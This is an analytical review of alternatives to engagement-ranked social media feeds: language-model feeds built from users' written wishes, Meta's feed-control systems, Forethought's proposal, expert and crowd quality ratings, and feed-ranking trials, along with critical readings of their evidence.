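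1. The user describes the feed they want. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns the description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, and the user can edit both.
2. The system collects recent posts from those sources.
3. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's criteria. A post on something the user strongly prefers gets 8 or more, while a post the user never wants to see gets 0 and disappears.
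4. The system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses.

This ranking doesn't use the user's own clicks. Popularity does count other people's likes, reposts and replies, so engagement still affects the ranking unless the user turns popularity down.

A platform with billions of items can't run a large model on all of them for every request. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model judge how well films matched about 220,000 simulated requests, then trained smaller models to imitate its judgements. The smaller models turn each film and each request into a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists together gives an estimate of the match. The platform can prepare the films' numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one fresh calculation. The request can also bring in items from the whole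 catalogue, whereas a tool that only re-ranks can only use items the engagement system has already picked.

The estimated match then becomes one more term in the ranking score:

score = engagement score + w × match between item and request

In the earlier example, the quarrel scored 1.35 on predicted engagement and the practical guide 1.08. Suppose the user writes "teach me something useful and spare me the arguments", and the model gives the guide a match of 0.9 and the quarrel 0.1. The guide ranks above the quarrel once w exceeds 0.27 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.34.

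The user writes the request, but the platform normally sets its weight, w. A platform could accept every request but set w so low that the feed barely changes, which is one form of what El Malki and colleagues call "user agency theatre". Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set w themselves. In a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, participants felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations than they did with ordinary filters, and engagement did not fall.

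Users can also state their aims without writing anything. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave people sliders for the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used to compare X's feed with what its users care about. Each slider sets a weight between −1 and 1. GPT-4o scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5. A post thanking hospital nurses, with 6 for caring and 0 for achievement, gets 6 points. A post about a nurse winning an award, with 4 for caring and 6 for achievement, gets 4 − 3 = 1.

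GPT-4o's labels are reasonably good. On average, its scores were 0.95 points from the average of several human raters, while a single human rater's scores were 1.07 points from the others'.

### How well do the feeds follow instructions?

In the Bonsai study, seven people each checked 60 posts against the instructions behind the feeds. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% to be things the user had asked not to see. Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. All but one were academics, and they were already active on Bluesky, which attracts people who like to adjust their feeds.

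Some participants found posts they would otherwise have missed, or could now follow a colleague's research without seeing the colleague's political posts. One participant also enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without worrying about how the algorithm would interpret it. Under engagement ranking, every like also influences what the feed shows next, a side effect that a feed built from written intentions removes.

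Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. Participants saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one ranked by values and the other by X. In an experiment with 141 people, the researchers ranked by a single value that mattered to the participant, and people picked the right feed 76% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In another experiment, 250 people set the value sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, but those who moved several did so only 62% of the time.

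Forty-seven of these people could move all 19 sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the order of posts in these participants' feeds with X's order and found almost no relationship, with an average correlation of 0.06. Their conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see is too strong, because sorting the posts alphabetically would also produce a correlation near zero. All the posts came from X's "For You" feed, so the algorithm had already chosen them for that user. The experiments measured whether people recognised the value-ranked feed, not whether they preferred it.

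More detailed instructions do not necessarily produce a better feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews drew out wishes that participants had not thought to write down. Participants nearly always approved the additions, yet they did not prefer the resulting feeds. One problem was that most descriptions did not show which wishes mattered most, so a broad request for new places and interesting ideas could easily outweigh 170 words on the inner workings of fashion houses. The researchers have since added a step for people to rank their priorities.

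### Asking while people watch

Preferences written on a settings page soon go out of date, and users may forget they exist. Barua and colleagues designed Compass, their extension for YouTube Shorts, to prompt people while they watch. A user creates a preference by naming something to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games". Compass reads the queue of upcoming videos, has a language model describe each one, and compares the descriptions with the user's preferences. When a match is unclear, it shows a small question beside the video. If a user dislikes a gaming clip after watching several, Compass offers to add video games to the user's list of things to avoid.

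The Compass extension has no access to YouTube's ranking score, so it influences the recommendations from outside. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend similar ones. It can also insert videos into the feed directly and remove unwanted ones before the user sees them.

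In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version, in which they had to visit a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Together they completed 62 sessions of about half an hour each.

| Measure (average per person) | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching something they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
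| Videos matching something they wanted to avoid | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Changes made to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |

All the differences except the one for unwanted videos were statistically significant. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their time as better spent, which is the trial's closest measure of welfare, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap in matching videos is large, but participants did not say whether they were glad to have watched them. Barua and colleagues describe these as videos users "wanted to see", but a model had matched them to the preferences participants had written. When participants labelled 408 pairs of videos and preferences themselves, the matching method agreed with them only moderately well. Some increase was also guaranteed because Compass itself inserted matching videos.

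The two groups differed from the start. Five of the seven people with the simpler version reported using social media for at least two hours a day, and none of the eight Compass users did. With so few participants, this difference could explain why one group attended to its preferences and the other didn't. The researchers recruited people they knew or heard of by word of mouth, and assigned them to the two versions alternately instead of at random. The simpler version was also catching up, as its share of matching videos rose by about six percentage points per session while the share for Compass stayed level. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive, which seems right.

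The trial's best evidence is about behaviour. Participants with the simpler version made only one change to their preferences in total, and one participant forgot the system was there. Compass users made 92 changes, 73 of them in the feed itself. People will adjust their preferences if the option appears in front of them, at least over ten days and when paid $80.

### What Meta's tests found

Meta has tried two related systems on live traffic, with far larger samples than the academic trials. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe one that accepts typed requests, spoken requests and taps. A language model keeps a written profile of what each person likes and dislikes. A smaller model scores candidate posts against the profile, and the system removes those that score too low. It then ranks the rest by:

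final score = α × match with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

α plays the same role as w in the earlier formula, and again the platform chooses it.

The published A/B test ran for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. People in the test group could tap "pills", short reasons for their reaction that a language model wrote to suit the post, but could not type or speak requests. The control group had fixed options such as "spam". The test group dismissed 1.70% fewer posts than the control group, disliked 2.74% fewer, and consumed 0.16% more content on new interests.

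The improvement came from the ranking. When Meta added the new pills without changing which posts people saw, people clicked more, but dismissals and dislikes did not fall significantly. Profiles also contained information the existing ranking had missed. Meta already predicted how likely each person was to press "show less" on a post, but the predictions were almost the same whether or not the post fitted that person's stated wishes.

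The other system is CLEAR, which supports a feature called "Your Algorithm" on Instagram. A language model lists a person's apparent interests in plain words, and the person can delete entries or add new ones. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) asked 393 people to rate the interests displayed to them, and participants judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested, and 29% had been passing interests. Watching is often poor evidence of a lasting interest, and the feature lets users correct wrong inferences drawn from it.

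Users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of those videos would have arrived anyway. In a randomised experiment, switching off all the systems for delivering videos on requested interests reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

CLEAR has had more trouble with removals. Meta already filtered out topics that people had asked not to see, but related videos still appeared. Compared with that filter alone, also ranking similar content lower made unwanted interests 11.8% less likely to reappear the same day and 24.0% less likely after four weeks. Guo and colleagues do not report how often unwanted interests reappeared, so a person who deletes "celebrity gossip" may still see quite a lot of it.

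They also compared how people responded to videos that matched an interest they had declared and to other recommendations on Instagram Reels. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds. This comparison was not randomised, and the two sets may have differed in length, quality or how well they suited the viewer.

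Neither system has been shown to make users better off. Xu and colleagues measured clicks, dismissals, dislikes and consumption. Guo and colleagues measured deliveries, likes, skips and viewing time, and their one survey was about whether a list of interests was accurate. Neither paper reports whether the total time people spent on the platforms changed. A fall in dislikes probably means fewer annoying posts, which is worth having, but users could still regret the time they spent even if they disliked no posts.

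### A proposal to ask days later

Forethought, a research group that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, has published the fullest proposal for a feed that follows people's considered wishes. Its note *Design Sketches* (January 2026) describes "aligned recommender systems", feeds that people would enjoy at the time and still be happy to have viewed weeks later.

The system would gather items from many places, including people the user follows, articles saved for later and highly rated work on subjects the user has mentioned. Where an item sat behind a paywall, the system could pay for it. To learn what the user endorses, it would combine several kinds of evidence:

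- The user would rate some items a few days after seeing them.
- Occasional interviews would draw out more considered views and help interpret the rest of the data.
- The system would note what naturally attracts the user, and which items led to further reading that proved worthwhile or empty.
- It would also learn when the user would rather have done something else, such as take a nap or go for a walk.

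Users could steer the feed at any time with requests such as "I need something light but not mindless". The system could optionally also recognise their mood and the patterns in their day.

Forethought's system would fix the main weakness of Kuaishou's ranking, which is trained on surveys that people answer while the video is still playing. It could also learn that the best recommendation at midnight is to stop watching. That would go further than Compass, where people mostly wrote preferences about topics and seldom about how long or how compulsively they watched.

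Forethought says developers could bring such a system to market by building add-ons that filter existing feeds or by starting new platforms. Platforms that depend on advertising might resist the add-ons. In either case, Forethought suggests beginning with people who are already unhappy with social media, since they may be willing to pay and to put up with a clumsy early product.

Forethought presents the note as rough and raises several doubts about it. People may not understand what they want from their feeds, or may misjudge afterwards which items were useful. A good system needs plenty of data on users' long-term preferences, but people will supply that data only if the system is already good. Many people will not seek out such a product, and those who do will have to trust it. Forethought writes that none of the individual steps looks too demanding for current AI, although making the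 whole system reliable might be.

The note's central commercial claim is that people should prefer these feeds, "at least on reflection". That qualification matters a lot because people usually aren't reflecting when they open an app while waiting in a queue. In the models of temptation described earlier, a recommendation they would endorse may then lose to whatever else is on the phone. Forethought partly addresses this by requiring that the feed be enjoyable at the time. It is unclear whether there is enough material that people both enjoy now and endorse later, and the answer probably varies a lot from person to person.

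### The problem of unused controls

All these systems depend on users saying what they want, and most users don't. The workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use even the simple controls that platforms already offer. Barua and colleagues note that on platforms with custom feeds, only a small fraction of users ever build one. Xu and colleagues concede that people who rarely use the controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

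One explanation is that users don't find the work worthwhile. Even among Bonsai's volunteers, only four of the 15 put significant effort into refining their feeds. Five were content with their first attempt and barely changed it. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up or started new ones. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to stay lazy, which is reasonable for something people use to relax.

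People may also have learned that the buttons do little. Carroll and colleagues cite Mozilla research which found that existing controls are often ineffective. Several Bonsai participants complained that they had told Twitter or Bluesky to show less of something and kept seeing it. In the Compass trial, Compass users pressed "like" and "dislike" more than the other group did, possibly because they could see that the buttons had an effect.

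Platforms need to ask less of people if effort is the obstacle, for example by offering a button to tap, and to provide controls that visibly work if the obstacle is distrust. Compass did both at once, so its trial can't separate their effects.

Because few people use these controls, a small average effect in a production test could also mean a large benefit for those who do. Meta's 2.74% fall in dislikes is probably an average that includes many people who never tapped a pill. If 5% of users tapped them, these users had disliked posts as often as everyone else, and the system halved their dislikes, the average would fall by 2.5%. The paper does not report how many users tapped a pill.

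The default ranking still decides what people see if they don't tell the feed what they want. A platform could answer critics by pointing to a powerful control that 97% of its users never open. Controls are most useful to people who know what they want and have the energy to ask for it, and these are probably not the people who most regret their scrolling.

### Is a written wish a reflective preference?

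People who write down what they want to see may describe the person they would like to be. For example, someone might ask for long history videos despite never having finished one. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a normal use of their system, which they trained on ten kinds of request, including "aspirational requests for personal growth".

A request made in words may reflect what the user endorses on reflection, or the user may have chosen it because it sounded good, as the man with the video-game clips did when he ticked "science". The wording alone isn't enough to tell which. Kim and colleagues found that people who composed feeds for an invented person considered them an improvement in both satisfaction and quality, but nobody then used one of these feeds for an extended period.

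The Instagram figures would make sense if declared interests were partly aspirational. People who say they want to learn to paint might like a painting video, because liking it takes a moment and fits their plans, and then not watch it. But the figures could also result from recommendations that are too broad. When somebody adds an interest that Instagram has no record of, the system starts by finding videos on the topic in general, and a person who loves watercolours may have no use for a lesson on spray paint.

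Asking people later would help to distinguish these explanations. If somebody skips most of the painting videos but says a few days afterwards that they were glad to be offered them, the wish was probably reflective, and the system should keep offering them. If they say they had forgotten about painting, the system should stop. The delayed ratings in Forethought's sketch are therefore more valuable than another way of entering requests, but no test described here has collected them.

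Wishes made mid-session have the opposite weakness. Barua and colleagues call the preferences in Compass reflective, but participants often created them in reaction to whatever was on the screen, such as the sitcom *Malcolm in the Middle* or Beatles history. Events in their daily lives prompted others, such as a request for New York restaurants. Serving these genuine interests may well improve a feed, but a good engagement system would be designed to find most of them too. Requests to avoid AI-generated junk or violent clips are more informative, because people might keep watching such videos while wishing they weren't in the feed.

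Some considered wishes are also hard to put into words. One Bonsai participant tried and failed to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt wrong writing that down when other people had to live through the conflict. A third felt bad about writing rules for which news to see, even though they knew an ordinary feed would create an echo chamber anyway. An engagement system would have let all three get much the same result by scrolling past posts they didn't want, without having to state their wishes.

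### Who sees the wishes

A written request can reveal more than a click. A platform might guess from someone's viewing that they are anxious about a war, but a user who asks to see less about it has told the platform directly. The most useful requests will often be the most personal, such as those from people recovering from an eating disorder or people who have just lost a child.

An add-on exposes this information to new parties. Bonsai stored its users' feeds and settings on the researchers' server and used a language model hosted on Microsoft's cloud service. Compass sends its model requests to OpenAI. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used an extension that fetched posts from each participant's X feed, and their system then used GPT-4o to label the posts. Study participants agree to this for a few days, but a commercial add-on would need the same access for years.

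When a platform runs the system itself, the data stays with a company that already has the user's viewing history. Guo and colleagues say CLEAR keeps each person's stated preferences in that person's own records and shares only general information about an interest, such as whether it is sensitive. Users can at least see and correct part of what the company has inferred about them. But the company gets a cleaner profile than it could build from behaviour alone, and its filters can block an interest that a user tries to add.

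Forethought's version would need to know the most about its users, because it could draw on their moods, daily routines and interviews as well as what they watch. The note says developers should be able to show how they keep data secure. One Bonsai participant went further and wanted the whole system to be open source, so that outsiders could check that it did not manipulate what users had told it.

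## What can expert judgement add, and where does it fail?

Experts can tell a platform whether an item is accurate, which its users often cannot judge. Someone who watches a video about migraines may enjoy it, call it worth their time and ask for more like it without learning that the advice was wrong. Thinking it over later won't help unless they also check the facts. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to serve what a user would want with more information, and an expert rating is one way to supply that information. But experts know much less about which comedy a particular person would enjoy, and they may have their own ideas about what other people ought to watch.

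### The feed that seemed most insightful

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; further version 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that compared five ways of choosing posts. The feed people liked best left them with the least accurate beliefs.

First, the researchers recruited 500 Americans, aiming for equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The participants read 72 short posts arguing for or against six claims, and upvoted, downvoted or passed on each post. Three of the claims had no right answer, such as that religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that would soon prove true or false. The forecast that July 2023 would be the hottest July on record turned out to be true, while those about American share prices and President Biden's approval rating turned out to be false.

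Then 1,000 new participants rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100, read three of the posts about it, and rated their belief again. The posts depended on the ranking rule that the researchers had assigned to them:

| Ranking rule | Posts that a liberal participant saw |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes from everyone, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from liberals |
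| Bridging-based | Those with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most conservative upvotes and liberal passes, added together |

Participants gave the personalised feed more upvotes and fewer downvotes than any other, and rated its posts more insightful. It also produced the least accurate forecasts and the least agreement on the claims without a right answer.

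No expert rated anything for the intelligence-based feed. Burton and colleagues reasoned that a post one side values and the other ignores may contain a fact the other side would rather not hear. The rule counts passes but not downvotes, so it favours posts that liberals ignore over posts they downvote.

To compare the feeds, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and measured how much each group's errors fell after reading. The table shows the chance that a group with the intelligence-based feed improved more than a group with another feed, averaged over the three forecasts. A 50% chance would mean no difference.

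| Intelligence-based feed compared with | Error of the group's average forecast | Average error of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement, not personalised | 17% | 25% |

The intelligence-based feed performed better than three of the alternatives but clearly worse than ordinary engagement ranking. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton describes it as more accurate than "both random and engagement-based ranking". In the 2024 results, that is true only of the personalised version.

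Participants rated the ordinary engagement feed the least civil and most emotional of the five. They also rated it less insightful than the bridging-based and intelligence-based feeds, although it improved accuracy more than the intelligence-based feed did. Ratings of insight were therefore a poor guide to how much a feed improved accuracy.

Everyone in the experiment with the ordinary engagement feed saw the same three posts on each claim, so that feed's success at forecasting rests on only nine posts. One good argument about July temperatures could have made a large difference. The effects varied a lot between topics, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), neither alternative to engagement ranking was best in every situation. Participants judged how insightful the posts were straight after reading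 them, giving one answer for all six topics. Someone who learned in August how the forecasts had turned out might have answered differently. The results are a good reason not to treat approval as a sign of accuracy, but they don't show that experts would have chosen better posts.

### Weaker sources get more likes

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) used expert ratings to measure the quality of news sources. The researchers collected nearly 11 million posts that linked to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They used existing quality scores from 0 to 1 for 11,520 websites. Another team had built these scores by combining six sets of ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and estimating missing ratings statistically. Infowars, a site known for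 conspiracy theories, scored close to 0, and Reuters scored close to 1.

Mosleh and colleagues compared posts by the same user, so differences in fame or writing skill between users could not explain the results. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sources drew more likes and reshares on average than their links to higher-quality ones. The difference between the lowest and highest quality was about 7%. But links to higher-quality sources were far more common and received much more engagement in total.

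Ranking algorithms can't fully explain the pattern, because it was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. It seems to come more from a weak response to a few big outlets, such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, than from enthusiasm for bad sites. Paywalls do not account for it. Perhaps followers have already seen those stories elsewhere, in which case the lack of a like is weak evidence of what they think of the journalism.

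A 7% difference would be easy to correct. If a link to the worst source has an engagement score of 1.07 and a link to the best has 1.00, adding the quality score with any weight above 0.07 ranks the better source first. But individual posts differ by much more than 7%, so a weight that small would mostly change the order of posts with similar engagement scores.

### Four ways to bring experts into a ranking

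In the earlier example, a video of a quarrel scored 1.35 on predicted engagement and a practical guide scored 1.08. A platform that wants to take account of expert judgement can add a term for quality:

score = engagement score + w × quality

It can get the quality figure, or do without one, in four ways:

- Experts score each item. If they give the guide 0.9 and the quarrel 0.3, the guide ranks first once w exceeds 0.27 ÷ 0.6, or 0.45.
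- Experts score sources, and each item inherits its source's score. If both videos come from the same channel, they get the same quality score and the quarrel stays ahead at any weight.
- Experts write guidelines, and trained raters apply them. The raters can compare the feeds that two sets of weights produce, and the platform keeps the weights behind the better feed. The score then needs no quality term.
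- A model learns from experts' labels and predicts a score for every item. Uncertain predictions tend to lie close together. If the model gives the guide 0.7 and the quarrel 0.5, w has to exceed 1.35 before the guide moves ahead.

Swedish Radio bases its ranking on scores it gives each item, instead of adding the scores to predicted engagement. Zachrison (2020), the broadcaster's head of digital news development, describes the system in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*. The broadcaster rates each item's importance as extraordinary, large, standard or light, and its lifespan as short, standard or long. For public service value, editors consider, for example, whether the story reports from a neglected area or includes the people affected.

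The system converts these ratings into points, which start falling once the story is published. A major story might begin with 25 points and lead the page, but a newer story of standard importance can overtake it within a couple of hours. In September 2020, local newsrooms began letting the algorithm order their websites and playlists, which editors had done by hand. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) still listed the ratings among the tools saving time across 33 newsrooms.

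Editors were reluctant to use the whole scale and rated most stories "standard", which left the algorithm little besides age to rank them by. Their criteria are also closer to engagement than one might expect, since editors give a story credit for conveying strong emotions and for compelling storytelling.

The ratings may have changed the journalism more than the ranking did. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, found that the system affected the organisation mainly through classifying stories rather than sorting them. Reporters spent less time at their desks and recorded more sound on location because the ratings rewarded it. Re-ranking finished posts could not have had this effect. But the same data let managers audit journalists' work continuously, and an earlier study, *Managing Public Service*, found that the project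 also served to generate data about journalists' activities inside the organisation. Editors who know that managers are watching the scores may stop scoring stories honestly.

YouTube relies on experts to choose sources for health information. When someone searches for a medical condition, the results may include a shelf of videos from approved channels. For emergencies such as choking or a heart attack, YouTube may pin a shelf of first-aid videos to the top. According to YouTube's *Introducing new ways to help you find answers to your health questions*, the company selected sources using principles from an expert panel convened by the US National Academy of Medicine. The National Health Service reviewed those principles for the British version.

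Experts therefore helped decide what makes a channel trustworthy, but nobody claims that a doctor has checked each video. Individuals and organisations without accreditation have to apply for access to the features, however much they know.

Google Search shows how guidelines for raters work at a very large scale, although it is not a recommender. More than 10,000 raters use Google's guidelines, which run to over 170 pages, to assess the expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness of web pages. A health site with content from doctors at a medical institution would rate well. Raters look for signs of expertise, which takes less knowledge than judging the medicine. They also compare current search results side by side with those from a proposed change and explain which set is better.

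Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests in 2023 and says the ratings "do not directly impact ranking". PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* reports that Google's Pandu Nayak testified in an American antitrust case that a ranking model called RankEmbed uses search logs together with raters' scores. Hobo Web's *How human quality raters are used*, a search consultant's reading of the court's opinion, accepts that a low rating does not push down the page that received it. But many ratings together affect ranking indirectly, by training the model on which kinds of page to rank lower.

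Some European public broadcasters are testing a large language model that scores articles on editors' values. YepNews' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* explains that the model rates each article from 0 to 5 on four values, such as depth of analysis and whether it includes voices that readers seldom hear. Editors can see the criteria behind a score and correct the score, and the system learns from their corrections. This lets a few editors cover thousands of articles a day. However, if they mostly look at the highest-scoring articles, they will rarely correct a good one that the model wrongly scored 0.

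### Do viewers accept experts' choices?

A broadcaster might worry that experts' choices will drive viewers away. Herm-Stapelberg and Rothlauf's *The crowd against the few* compared the effects of expert and automated recommendations on an online video service, where more than 6,000 users agreed to take part. The business school ESCP's summary, *When experts beat the crowd*, treats the study as evidence that experts can sometimes do better.

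*The Impact of Expert Knowledge on User Behavior in Recommender Systems* (Herm-Stapelberg, 2020) reports a companion trial of a live recommender on a large television network's video service, using rules built by experts the network employed. Viewers watched about as many clips and visited about as often as with a standard recommender. But the experts' rules concentrated viewing in a few popular categories, so employing experts does not guarantee that people will see a wider range of programmes. Clips watched and visits both measure engagement, so these results can reassure a broadcaster about its audience but don't show that viewers were better off.

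### When one rating can serve everyone

An expert rating is the same for every user, so it works well when an item's value depends mainly on something everyone needs, and badly when it depends on personal taste. Suppose an expert correctly rates two videos on back pain at 6 and 2, and personal taste can change the gap between them by at most 2 points. The higher-rated video is then better for everyone. If the expert rates two comedies at 6 and 5, and taste can change the gap by 8 points, many viewers would prefer the lower-rated one.

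In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested this idea in an online market for quizzes. Each participant started with £2.50. They could keep it and do a dull counting task, or pay £1.70 to take one of two ten-question quizzes about public figures and earn 45p for each correct answer. Participants entered one at a time, in sequences of 30, and in most versions of the experiment they saw star ratings from earlier participants.

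In some of these markets, one quiz was easier for everybody. Once ratings had built up, they raised average earnings by 14% compared with a market without ratings. The share of quiz-takers who picked the easier quiz rose from 32% to 73%.

In other markets, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. Shared ratings made no clear difference to average earnings, but they affected who earned the money. Each extra star in favour of the younger group's quiz raised the earnings of people under 30 by 77p and lowered those of people over 50 by about 19p, although that loss could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. Which quiz took the lead depended partly on who happened to arrive early.

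When Bohren and colleagues showed ratings separately for each age group, later participants earned 13% more than those who saw shared ratings. A personal recommendation, calculated mainly from age, did about as well.

The raters in this study were ordinary participants, and welfare meant money earned, so its relevance to experts is indirect. But competence and honesty would not have solved the problem. In the pretest, people under 30 earned an average of £3.89 from the quiz for their age group and £2.46 from the quiz for people over 50. A panel of excellent judges who were all over 50 could honestly recommend the quiz that suited them, and young people who followed that advice would earn about £1.43 less on average.

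Platforms have reason to use group ratings for taste but shared ratings for accuracy. Burton's personalised feed split ratings by group, showing liberals what other liberals had upvoted, and its users made the least accurate forecasts. People of different ages can do best on different quizzes, but whether July 2023 was the hottest on record does not depend on who rates the claim. Importance lies somewhere between taste and accuracy. A hospital closure matters much more to people nearby, which is one reason Swedish Radio leaves ratings to its local desks.

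### Who decides what is good for whom?

Expert-informed ranking can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. How serious this objection is depends on whose aims the expert serves. A person who searches for how to stop bleeding wants instructions that work, and a shelf of reliable first-aid videos helps them achieve their own aim. As with the two identical energy tariffs, almost everyone agrees about what counts as a mistake. But an editor who puts a foreign election above the football is also deciding what people should care about.

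Zachrison is open about this second role, and writes that Swedish Radio exists to tell listeners the most important news and help them find items that broaden their perspectives. A public broadcaster has a mandate for this, and its listeners know roughly what to expect. People would have much less reason to trust a social media company that did the same to a billion users.

Defenders of expert ranking can reply that somebody always decides how a feed is ranked. Engineers choose the weights on likes and replies, so removing experts does not leave the ranking to users alone. This is true, but we still have to decide which experts to trust and how much weight to give them.

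Making expert ranking opt-in answers the objection more directly, since people who ask a doctor or an editor for help are not being overruled. But most users never change such settings, and those who most need reliable medical information may be among the least likely to opt in. YouTube's shelf is a sensible compromise because it puts approved videos where people will see them, appears only in health searches, and leaves videos from other sources in the results.

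### Can the crowd replace the experts?

Experts also have biases, and those who rate news sites are easily accused of political bias. Right-leaning outlets tend to receive lower scores, and across the seven platforms that Mosleh and colleagues studied, the average quality of news was much lower on platforms with more right-leaning news. A feed that ranked by these scores would demote conservative outlets more often than liberal ones. Even if every score were fair, many conservatives would see this as political censorship.

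Mosleh and colleagues reply that politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate news sites much as experts do. They cite work by Pennycook and Rand, which found that these groups' ratings correlated extremely highly with those of professional fact-checkers and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Balanced groups also find a similar difference in quality to the one experts find between the sources that people on the left and right share. Since these groups are half conservative, the difference is hard to attribute to liberal bias among fact-checkers.

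The balance is essential because a group's political makeup affects its average rating. Suppose that liberals rate an outlet 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness and conservatives rate it 2. An evenly split group gives it 3, but a group that is 80% liberal gives it 3.6. Collecting more ratings from a group with the same makeup would not correct this error.

The agreement between crowds and experts is good evidence that fact-checkers do not simply impose their politics. But both groups could still be wrong, since they could share a prejudice in favour of famous outlets. A high correlation also shows only that the two groups rank websites similarly, not that ordinary people can judge a particular article, let alone whether two drugs are safe to take together. When hardly anyone in the crowd understands a question, the average answer may be no better than a guess.

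People give weaker news sources slightly more likes, but when asked directly which sources are trustworthy, they largely agree with fact-checkers. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap among young adults. People may know quite well which sources are good but not think about it while they scroll. If so, a platform could get something close to expert ratings by asking a balanced random sample of people "Do you trust this source?" That question is likely to get a more useful answer than "Was this insightful?"

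A platform that uses a crowd still has to decide who belongs in it. In a case study of Reddit's politics forum, *Cura* (2023) used six sets of curators with different perspectives to filter the same pool of posts. A post qualified for a set's feed if the system expected at least half of that set to upvote it. The six feeds had very different content. Balancing Democrats and Republicans is an obvious choice in the United States, but the decision would be harder in a country with seven parties or in a dispute that divides people by religion or age.

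One response is to offer several panels and let users choose between them. A film lover could follow critics with similar tastes, just as the quiz-takers did better with ratings from their own age group. But on matters of fact, a choice of panels would also let someone who distrusts vaccines pick a panel that distrusts them too. A platform could reasonably offer a choice of panels for films and recipes but use a single standard for first aid. Someone would then have to decide which subjects are matters of fact, and that decision would be controversial.

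### Cost and scale

Swedish Radio can rate every story because it produces only hundreds a day and already employs editors to read them. Large platforms cannot do this. Google ran 719,326 quality tests in 2023, or about 2,000 a day, but it processes billions of searches a day. That is at most about one test for every million searches.

Rating sources takes far less work than rating individual posts. Mosleh and colleagues used scores for 11,520 websites to grade nearly 11 million posts, or around 950 per website. But a publisher's score applies equally to its best investigation and its worst celebrity gossip, and it doesn't help rate a video that an individual filmed at home. New sources also start without a score. If the platform gives them a low one, it protects established outlets from competition, but if it gives them an average one, a banned or discredited site can start again under another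 name.

A model trained on experts' judgements can also score the kitchen video, but with more errors. Its mistakes are also harder for the person who filmed the video to challenge, because no expert made the judgement. The broadcasters' system therefore lets editors inspect and change each score, which is practical for a news site but not for billions of posts. A large platform would probably have to reserve its experts' time for subjects where errors do the most harm, such as medicine, and for checking a sample of the model's scores, including scores for items ranked too low for anyone to see.

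## Are people better off when their feeds are ranked differently?

The evidence so far does not show that people are measurably better off when their feeds are ranked differently. Researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of people for anything from a week to six months, and none of the trials that measured general well-being found a clear effect on it. Some found smaller benefits. Users of one new ranking were less angry while they scrolled, and users of another enjoyed the platform more.

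Most of these trials focus on politics and usually measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. A country probably benefits when its citizens dislike each other less, but people who warm slightly to the other party are not necessarily happier or more satisfied with their feed. Only users' answers about mood, experience and well-being show whether they benefited themselves.

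### Five rankers, three platforms, six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials, compared five new rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 Americans. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election and inauguration. Stray led both this trial and the earlier work on building human values into recommenders.

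Participants installed a Chrome extension. Whenever they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension intercepted the first posts, usually up to 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw the feed. It took half a second to reply to everyone, including the control group, so a slower feed could not explain any differences between groups.

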